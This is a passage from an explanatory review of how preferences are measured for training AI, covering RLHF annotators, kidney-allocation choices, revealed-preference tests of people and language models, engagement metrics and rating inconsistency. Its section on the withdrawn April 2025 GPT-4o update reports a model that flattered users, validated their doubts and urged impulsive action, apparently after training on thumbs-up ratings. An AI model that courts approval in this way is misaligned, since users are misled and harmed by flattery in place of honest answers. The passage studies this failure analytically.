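The two accounts make the same prediction when people compare single chatbot answers, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. The predictions can differ when an annotator judges an AI agent partway through a long task. An agent that has spent an hour finding the cause of a bug may have less to show than one that has hidden the symptoms, but may be closer to fixing the program.

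### Changing people's answers to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same delivery task but tried to make people's choices fit the model. In each experiment, they steered one group towards choosing by total reward and another towards choosing by regret, and left a control group alone. Everyone first learned what each object and move was worth.

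In the first experiment, people saw each clip's total reward or regret on screen but were not told to use it. Developers could not do this in practice, because they would need to know the reward already. In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. In a follow-up, people received the same training and then judged clips from a new task with a spaceship.

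The last intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the total-reward group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule that the researchers were steering them towards.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (steered / control) | Match, control | Match, steered |
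|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Total reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then new task | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Total reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
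| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, people's choices matched regret more often than total reward, which supports Knox and colleagues' result. This also left less room for the interventions to increase agreement with regret. The researchers think fatigue also limited the effect of regret training in the spaceship task. People trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on total reward, and rated themselves worse at the calculation.

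Showing the numbers and training people on the same task had statistically significant effects for both rules. Training followed by a new task, and rewording the question, had significant effects only for total reward. However, the tests treated each person's 50 choices as independent, which they are not, so the results from groups of nine or ten people are less certain than they appear.

The researchers also excluded many people for failing a comprehension test or preferring to hit a sheep. They removed 33 of 60 people from the question experiment and 19 of 49 from the main training experiment, including nine of 19 in each of the control and total-reward groups but only one of 11 in the regret group. Because these exclusions came after the training, the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they had learned.

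Each group's choices fitted its own target rule best, which suggests that the training changed how people used what they knew. If it had only taught them more about the rewards, the trained group's choices should have fitted both rules better than the other groups' choices did.

### Better measurement or better compliance

An intervention like this can improve measurement by making the question clearer. A survey question about income is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it means income before or after tax. "Which path do you prefer?" is similarly ambiguous about whether to count what happens after the clip. Specifying this makes people's answers easier to interpret without changing what they want.

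The researchers knew the true rewards in the delivery task, so they could check whether measurement had improved. In most experiments, rewards learned from the steered choices led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices. The clearest exception was training people on total reward in the original task. Their choices fitted the algorithm's assumption much better than the control group's did, but the algorithm still learned to drive comparatively badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem with adding a constant to every move's reward. People can therefore follow a model closely without providing the information the algorithm needs.

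The training also required the total-reward group to set aside some of their own judgement by ignoring whether the van looked likely to score more later. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), agreement with the rule averaged 4.2 in this group and 6.3 in the regret group. The total-reward group's answers could still measure total reward accurately, and an algorithm that plans ahead could work out the later consequences itself. But the answers would mislead a developer who took them as these people's views on which path was better.

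With chatbot answers, developers don't know the true reward, so they can't run the same check. Training annotators to favour longer answers, for example, would make their choices more reliable but no more valid. Annotators may also adjust their choices without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they thought they were teaching an AI system how to behave.

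### Rules of thumb for allocating kidneys

The delivery task has known rewards, but many moral questions have no agreed answer, such as which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) examined how people say they make this choice and found that they often use rules of thumb. Some considered only whether a patient had any dependants, ignoring how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient.

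Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn such rules from a person's choices. It first converts each feature of a patient into points, using a separate rule h for each feature, then compares the totals:

P(A over B) = σ(sum over features of h(A's value) − h(B's value)).

Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having any dependants and one for each decade of life the transplant would add. Patient A has two dependants and would gain one decade, while patient B has one dependant and would gain two. A gets 2 points and B gets 3, so this person chooses B 73% of the time. A model with a fixed weight for each feature has to add as many points for the second dependant as for the first. With one point for each dependant, it would give both patients 3 points and predict an even split.

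The rule for one feature can also depend on another. For example, extra years of life might count only if a patient has no dependants. The researchers require each h to be monotonic, so if one extra decade of life counts in a patient's favour, a further decade cannot count against them.

The model follows from a few conditions on people's choices. Swapping the order of the patients must not affect the choice, and the probability of choosing patient A over patient C must follow from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. Every probability between 0 and 1 must also be possible. Together, these conditions imply that each patient has a single score and that the choice depends on the difference between scores. If the effects of changing two features also combine in a fixed way, the score can be split into points for each feature.

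Cousins and colleagues describe their conditions as weaker than those of classical choice theory, but a single score still rules out preference cycles. Counting features, one of the rules that people reported, can produce them. Suppose three patients have the following scores on three features, where higher is better:

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
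| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Choosing whichever option is better on more features can lead to circular preferences, as when A beats B on two features, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The researchers tested their model on five simulated people who used different rules of thumb. It predicted their choices better than the standard models shown for comparison, except for the person who only counted features.

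### Accuracy and explanation

The real choices came from two earlier studies. One had 15 participants, who each made about 383 usable choices, and the other had 40, who each made about 330. Cousins and colleagues fitted each model to each person separately, using 70% of that person's choices, and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

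| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | 5 simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Logit, fixed weight for each feature | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Logit, neural network for scores | 90 | 78 | 77 |
| Drift-diffusion | 89 | 88 | not tested |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

The low scores of the third model, which the paper calls "Bradley–Terry", are not evidence against the logit formula, because the first two models use it too. A variant of the two-stage model uses a different formula and did about equally well. The neural network probably had too few choices from each person to learn from.

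For real people, the two-stage model was at most one point more accurate than a logit model with fixed weights, which gives little reason to think that it is closer to how they decide. Its main advantage is that people can read the rules it learns. For one participant, the first dependant mattered much more than the second, and years of life mattered only for patients without dependants. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for fixed weights and 70% for a decision tree.

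The researchers did not ask this participant whether the rules were right. Patients in that study had zero, one or two dependants, so the data could not show whether the participant applied a threshold at one dependant or gave gradually less value to each additional one. The simulated people are a better test because the researchers knew their rules. For one of them, the model correctly found thresholds at one dependant and at six years on the waiting list. Cousins and colleagues say user studies are still needed to test whether people understand and trust the learned rules.

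### When people change their minds about the same patients

Cousins and colleagues modelled the choices of people who had taken part in research on whether moral choices are stable. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, but the researchers varied the order of the features and the position of the patients to make these pairs harder to recognise.

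The analysis of the larger study included 52 participants. When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people made their usual choice about 99% of the time. For three pairs that divided participants, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people never changed an answer.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. They took longer, on average, when they departed from their usual choice, and excluding quick answers did not make the rest more stable. Among the divisive pairs, people changed their answers more often when a logit model fitted to each person's choices gave the two patients similar scores. This fits Thurstone's account of random error better than McFadden's, under which people would have repeated their answers.

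Unstable answers also limit how accurate any model can be. Across the six repeated pairs in the larger study, a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would have been right about 93% of the time. Cousins and colleagues tested their models on other pairs, which may have been easier or harder. If the limit was similar for those pairs, a more realistic model could have improved only slightly on their 90% accuracy.

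Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. On average, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% to 85% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% to 80% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having only 60 choices per session. When the researchers simulated someone who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 88% to 90% of pairs.

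Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They showed six pairs twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. These figures make people look more consistent than they were, because someone who answered a pair six times by tossing a coin would depart from their own most common answer only 34% of the time. A rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway to random answering. The sample may also have favoured careful people, since only a third of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks completed three sessions.

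The models fitted to each session agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some people came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. Prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for people with unstable answers and models than for people with stable ones.

A developer who wants an AI system to follow these preferences has to decide which ones to use. Someone might weigh eight features in the first session and two in the third. The later choices are the better guide if the person has thought carefully about what matters most, but the earlier ones are better if the person has grown tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show why someone changed.

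## Treating behaviour as preference: consistency tests, engagement and thumbs-up ratings

The people who chose between kidney patients knew that researchers were studying their choices. Companies have far more data from people who are just shopping, scrolling or chatting, and they often treat this behaviour as a record of what people want. Economists can check whether someone's purchases fit any stable preference, but a person can pass that check and still regret what they bought.

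### From Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying preferences through purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket when another costs no more, the purchase reveals that they like the first at least as much as the second. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) credits Sydney Afriat (1967) and Hal Varian (1982) with refining this idea into a test that needs only simple algebra.

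Suppose a shopper buys fruit in two different weeks:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket for $8 and spent the other $2 on two more apples. If more fruit is always better, they must prefer the week 1 basket to the week 2 basket. But in week 2 they could have bought the week 1 basket plus two more pears, so they must also prefer the week 2 basket. No utility function can rank each basket above the other. This argument depends on the assumption that more is better, because a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets could buy anything without contradiction.

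Contradictions can also span several purchases, like the preference cycles that no reward model can represent. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of any length. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from basket A to basket B, and at each step the shopper bought one basket when the next basket in the chain would have cost no more. GARP then requires that A cost at least as much as B when the shopper bought B.

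Afriat's theorem states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with quantity fits all of them. To look for one, give each purchased basket A a utility u(A) and a positive number m(A), the value of an extra dollar on the day of the purchase. For every pair of baskets, these numbers must satisfy

u(B) − u(A) ≤ m(A) × (cost of B − cost of A),

with both costs at the prices on the day the shopper bought A. In the fruit example, the cost difference is −$2 both times. So u(week 2) − u(week 1) would have to be negative, and so would u(week 1) − u(week 2), which is impossible.

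When suitable numbers exist, they also give a utility to baskets that the shopper never bought. A new basket's utility is the lowest value of u(A) + m(A) × (cost of the new basket − cost of A) across all purchases A. Many other utility functions would fit the same purchases.

### The efficiency index

GARP treats a tiny contradiction the same as a huge one. Afriat therefore also proposed a measure of how large the contradictions are, the critical cost efficiency index. It uses a number e between 0 and 1. A purchase of A counts as evidence that the shopper prefers A to B only if B cost at most e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e discards the weakest evidence first, and the index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear.

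In the fruit example, the other basket cost 8/10 of what the shopper spent each time. Both comparisons remain in place for any e above 0.8, so the index is 0.8. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, interpret such a score as wasting up to 20% of the budget.

The index depends entirely on the worst contradiction, so someone with a hundred consistent purchases and one pair of weeks like these can also score 0.8. Andrews (2026) also points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP, if the shopper could have bought one of the other baskets for exactly the amount they spent.

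### How often people pass

Few people pass GARP when they make many choices. Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided money among three investments 50 times, at different prices. Only 20 (13%) passed. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) calculates an average index of 0.870 for the same data. It calls the participants consumers, but they made their choices in a laboratory.

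Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, used two years of purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They totalled each customer's meat and vegetable purchases by month and found that 15.5% of customers passed the consistency test, with an average index of 0.946. The same customers also made 22 investment choices in an experiment, where 28.2% passed and the average index was 0.941. But customers who were consistent in the supermarket were no more likely to be consistent in the experiment. This casts doubt on some economists' use of the index to measure how well someone makes decisions in general.

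A high score also means less when a low one is hard to get. A shopper whose budget grows every month while prices stay the same will pass the test whatever they buy, because they could not have afforded the later baskets in earlier months. Researchers therefore compare people with simulated shoppers who choose at random, an idea that goes back to Gary Becker in 1962. In the supermarket data, only 6.2% of the scores from random choices were above 0.9.

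Chen and colleagues also made a harder comparison by shuffling each customer's own spending shares between months. Only 23% of customers scored significantly higher than their shuffled data, compared with 77% in the investment experiment. Much of the supermarket consistency may therefore come from people dividing their money roughly the same way every month, which produces a high index even when the shares are shuffled.

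People can also fail the test without making a mistake, because GARP assumes that tastes stay the same throughout the data. Someone may want more meat in winter or when guests are staying. Chen and colleagues found that the season and discounts affected how consistent people's purchases were.

### What a consistent shopper may still get wrong

Suppose Dana spends 40% of her weekly budget on cigarettes, whatever they cost. She passes GARP perfectly, because the utility function

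0.4 × log(cigarettes) + 0.6 × log(everything else)

predicts exactly this behaviour. She would pass if she loved smoking, and she would also pass if she had been trying to quit for years. Someone who spent 40% of their budget on a useless supplement, in the belief that it prevented cancer, would pass too. A machine that treated the fitted utility function as a goal would keep both of them well supplied.

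People whose choices fit a utility function may not be maximising anything. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which such people were often following simple rules of thumb. Splitting a budget equally between two goods, for example, always satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem can therefore show that a set of purchases is compatible with stable preferences, but showing that those preferences are informed, or that the person is happy with them, requires other evidence.

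### Testing language models

Researchers have also given GARP tests to language models. An early example, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. GPT-3.5 chose between two investments, between payments now and in a month, between payments to itself and to a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes, with 100 runs of each. GPT-3.5 was more consistent than a sample of Americans who did the same tasks.

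The researchers then changed how they presented the choices. In one version, they gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which leaves the available options unchanged. In another, they offered a menu of 11 options from the same budget. The table shows the average efficiency index.

| Choice | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, menu of 11 |
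|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People also became less consistent, but their drop was smaller than GPT-3.5's. Telling the model to act as someone of a particular age, sex or education made no difference. However, Andrews cites a later study in which giving the model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert, substantially reduced consistency. The near-perfect scores with the original wording therefore describe the model's answers to one kind of prompt.

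*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts GARP and the efficiency index to moral questions by asking models the same survey questions several times with different, overlapping sets of answers. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test whether newer models that prefer outcome A to outcome B also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model passed a comparison if its probability of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

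Without time to reason, the smallest, middle and largest GPT-5.4 models passed 25%, 54% and 41% of comparisons. With reasoning, they passed 58%, 74% and 59%. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also finds that reasoning models follow the axioms of rational choice most closely, while models without reasoning often violate basic ones.

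Andrews suggests making models more consistent by training them with an added penalty equal to 1 minus the efficiency index. He says this would not be enough, because a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals. Consistency may be more useful for prediction. Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on simulated shoppers who satisfied GARP, then tested it on the 154 laboratory participants, most of whom didn't. The training reduced the model's error in predicting their next choice by 31%.

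### When longer sessions mean less enjoyment

Social media companies have no prices from which to infer what users want, so they mostly use engagement (clicks, likes and time spent). *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

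In their model, a user looks at one item after another. The user's reflective self gets a utility of v from each item until it has had enough, and the time spent on each item would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. The user also has an impulsive self, which each item hooks with probability h. When that happens, the user goes straight on to the next item, even if the reflective self has had enough. The averages are

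items per session = 1/(1 − q) + h/(1 − h),

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × h/(1 − h).

The first term in each formula covers the items that the user wanted to see, and the second covers those they saw after they had had enough. The reflective self foresees all this and opens the app only if the net utility is positive. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

| Content | q | h | Items per session | Net utility |
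|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

A platform that measured only session length would see almost the same success in the second and third rows. If it kept making its content harder to put down, sessions would keep getting longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so better intentions wouldn't fix the problem.

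Engagement isn't always misleading in this model. Suppose content that is harder to put down is also more enjoyable, so that v rises from 2 towards 3 as h rises from 0 towards 1. With q = 0.9, net utility rises from 10 to 14.7 as sessions grow from 10 items to about 12, then falls, reaching zero at about 30 items. A platform can't tell from session length alone when net utility has started to fall. The model also counts only the reflective self's utility, and philosophers disagree about whether that self's preferences should always take priority.

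### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

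Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the most recent tweets. But participants in this study rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger than the recent ones (0.75 standard deviations more), and the algorithm's selection left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

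These effects are fairly small, and the study doesn't show what would happen if people used a different feed for months. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's feed. Nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, so asking people what they want may give them a calmer but more one-sided feed. The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had selected for engagement, so a platform with more tweets might do better. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility towards the other side fell a lot and the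 feed did not become more one-sided.

### The case for watching what people do

Stated preferences have problems of their own. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it. People can say in a survey that they want more foreign news without spending an evening reading it. Answers can also be aspirational. Someone may save ten documentaries to a list and then watch comedies every night. A service that relied on the list would recommend films that this person never starts, and comedies may well be the better choice after a long day at work.

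Behaviour is also much easier to collect than stated preferences. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, because these come from surveys and buttons such as "Do not recommend". People who answer the surveys or use the buttons may differ from those who don't. People can also recognise a song they like without being able to describe what they want to hear.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open an app, so a visit shows that the user expects to benefit, while a long session may not. But visits don't show how large the benefit is, because a user with a net utility of 1 opens the app as readily as one with a net utility of 20.

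### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies also let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are partly behaviour, because users give them during ordinary use, and partly stated opinion, usually given right after reading the answer.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

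OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considers this data useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and the company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

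A useful signal can have this effect if it is given too much weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 1.5 points higher on thumbs-up ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.5 lower overall, and training discourages it. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.25 higher, and training encourages it.

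Thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The results were good, but if users tend to reward agreement, a test based on their reactions will favour a sycophantic model for the same reason that training does. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because users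 seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This remedy differs from replacing behaviour with stated preferences, since a thumbs-up is already a kind of stated preference. Someone might give a thumbs-up to praise for their business plan and think much less of that answer after losing their savings. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour even if user tests looked good.

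## Whether ratings measure a preference at all

Someone who clicks thumbs-up has at least chosen to give an opinion, but paid annotators have to rate every response they are shown, even when they have no view. Survey researchers and psychologists have found since the 1960s that people without a view usually answer anyway, and that small changes to a question can change their answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for ratings of this kind before deciding how to combine annotators' judgements, and they looked for such ratings in two datasets of human ratings.

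### Missing, constructed and mismatched preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly related, as if many people had picked at random each time. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. Later research cited by Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results change a lot when "don't know" is an option.

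Non-attitudes make preferences look weaker, without favouring either answer, if the annotators who have them choose at random. Suppose half of the annotators have no view and pick at random, while the other half pick answer A 90% of the time. A then wins 70% of comparisons, and the logit model puts its reward 0.85 above the other answer's, compared with 2.20 if only the annotators with a view had been asked. The reward model would learn the same gap of 0.85 if every annotator had a view and picked A 70% of the time.

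Other people have reasons for their answers, but the reasons depend on the question. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported preference reversals, in which many people chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the one with the large prize. No single utility for each gamble can explain both answers. People may think about the odds when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they name a price. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever seems relevant at the time. Wording can also change people's choices, as when they read about a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate".

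An annotator might pick the shorter of two chatbot answers in a direct comparison, but score the longer one higher when rating each alone. Preferences that annotators construct only when asked can still be useful for training. If an annotator picks answer A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They worry more about choices that depend on things the model should not learn, such as the order of the answers.

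A third problem is that annotators may interpret the question differently, even when each has a firm view. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean kind. Psychologists say that such a question lacks measurement invariance, because it measures different things in different people. Checking for consistency would not reveal the problem, since both annotators could repeat their ratings perfectly. A developer can personalise the model to accommodate real differences in taste, but needs a better question when people have understood the original one differently.

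### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers on a scale up to 100, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Neither dataset was designed to test consistency, so they used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences they observed.

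| Dataset | Matched pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share of all pairs | Median annotator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The two rates for PRISM look contradictory, probably because they come from different sets of pairs. The overall rate gives more weight to people with many matched pairs, so it could also be lower if those people were unusually consistent, but 683 pairs is only about one for every two of the nearly 1,400 people who rated conversations in PRISM. In a robustness check in the paper's appendix, which uses 43,933 PRISM pairs, or about 31 per person, 54.9% were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%.

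That larger set seems to match only the prompts, not the answers. PRISM has about 68,000 answers to 27,000 prompts, because people often saw several answers to the same prompt. Many of the 43,933 pairs are therefore probably different answers to one question, such as the two about South Africa's president. A 15-point gap between those answers would be evidence of a preference, so the 56.4% probably doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves. The smaller set has a milder version of this problem, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

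The PluriHarms figure also includes differences that are not mistakes. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator gave that prompt the higher score. If these cases were not counted as inconsistent, the rate would be about 20%.

### The 44 repeated ratings

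Ghafouri and colleagues tried to separate changes of mind from differences between answers. They looked at 44 PRISM pairs in which one person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores at least 15 points apart. They classified each pair by judging the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the answer.

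One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. Someone else gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. When a person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that just repeated the prompt, the researchers attributed the difference to a measurement artefact, such as careless reading.

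| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests to produce something | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **14** | **4** | **1** |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these cases, but the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They do not report how many identical answers received similar scores both times, so we cannot tell whether the 25 came from around 50 repeated ratings, which would be alarming, or from 5,000, which would not.

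The researchers regard the strong link between content and classification as support for their categories, but some link was inevitable because they had used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible. The table also provides little evidence about the questions that worry them most, since all the non-attitudes concern pleasantries or facts and only four of the 44 cases involve moral or political content.

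A person's scores can also change while their preferences stay the same. People in PRISM often scored several answers together, so the same greeting might get 100 next to a garbled reply and 50 next to a friendlier one. That person could still rank the answers in the same order every time, and most reward models learn only from that order.

### The same request in different words

The seven PluriHarms pairs also tested framing, since the researchers judged three of them to be the same request in different words. People scored the two versions within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

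| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Scores more than 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding reactor safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

The reactor result looks like a framing effect, because the first wording alarmed people more on average. In the app example, individual scores moved a lot but in both directions, so the averages barely differed. That looks more like random error, or like people disagreeing about whether the requests were the same. One version said "without exploiting them" and the other asked for "detailed steps". A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to estimate how common framing effects are. The researchers also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of prompts and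 found a statistically significant effect for one pair.

In the four pairs where one prompt was meant to be worse, people scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher 8% of the time. The researchers interpret these reversals as non-attitudes, but acknowledge that some people may just have had different ideas about harm.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on a prompt. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and computed a ratio for each person and theme:

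variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of their scores.

A ratio near 1 means a person's scores within a theme vary as much as their scores for unrelated prompts. Most people's ratios were below 1, so their ratings had some structure. The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency pushes ratings towards leniency.

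However, prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, and the ratio counts any difference in scores as inconsistency. Suppose half of all prompts are harmless, and Eve and Frank both score those 0. Eve gives 100 to every harmful prompt. Frank sees degrees of harm, so he scores the five prompts about weapons 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and spreads his scores for other harmful prompts in the same way. For weapons, Eve's ratio is 0 and Frank's is about 0.77, even if each of them would repeat their own scores next week.

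Frank also has a lower average than Eve. People who rate nearly every harmful prompt close to the maximum have little room to vary within a theme, so the measure would tend to make strict people look more consistent than lenient people. Dividing by each person's overall variance doesn't remove this effect, because Eve's scores for harmless prompts keep her overall variance high.

The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators, and a panel judged a prompt harmful if most of its members scored it above 50. According to their appendix, removing the less consistent half of the annotators flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. The researchers report this figure as 18.6%, which appears to also include the 11 prompts that flipped when only the less consistent half voted.

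Removing the consistent people also flipped 11 verdicts, which matters for interpreting the 17. Panels drawn from a random half of the annotators would probably also disagree with the full group about borderline prompts. A changed verdict is not necessarily a better one. If lenient annotators have a different view of harm, removing them hides a real disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so developers could not use them to screen annotators.

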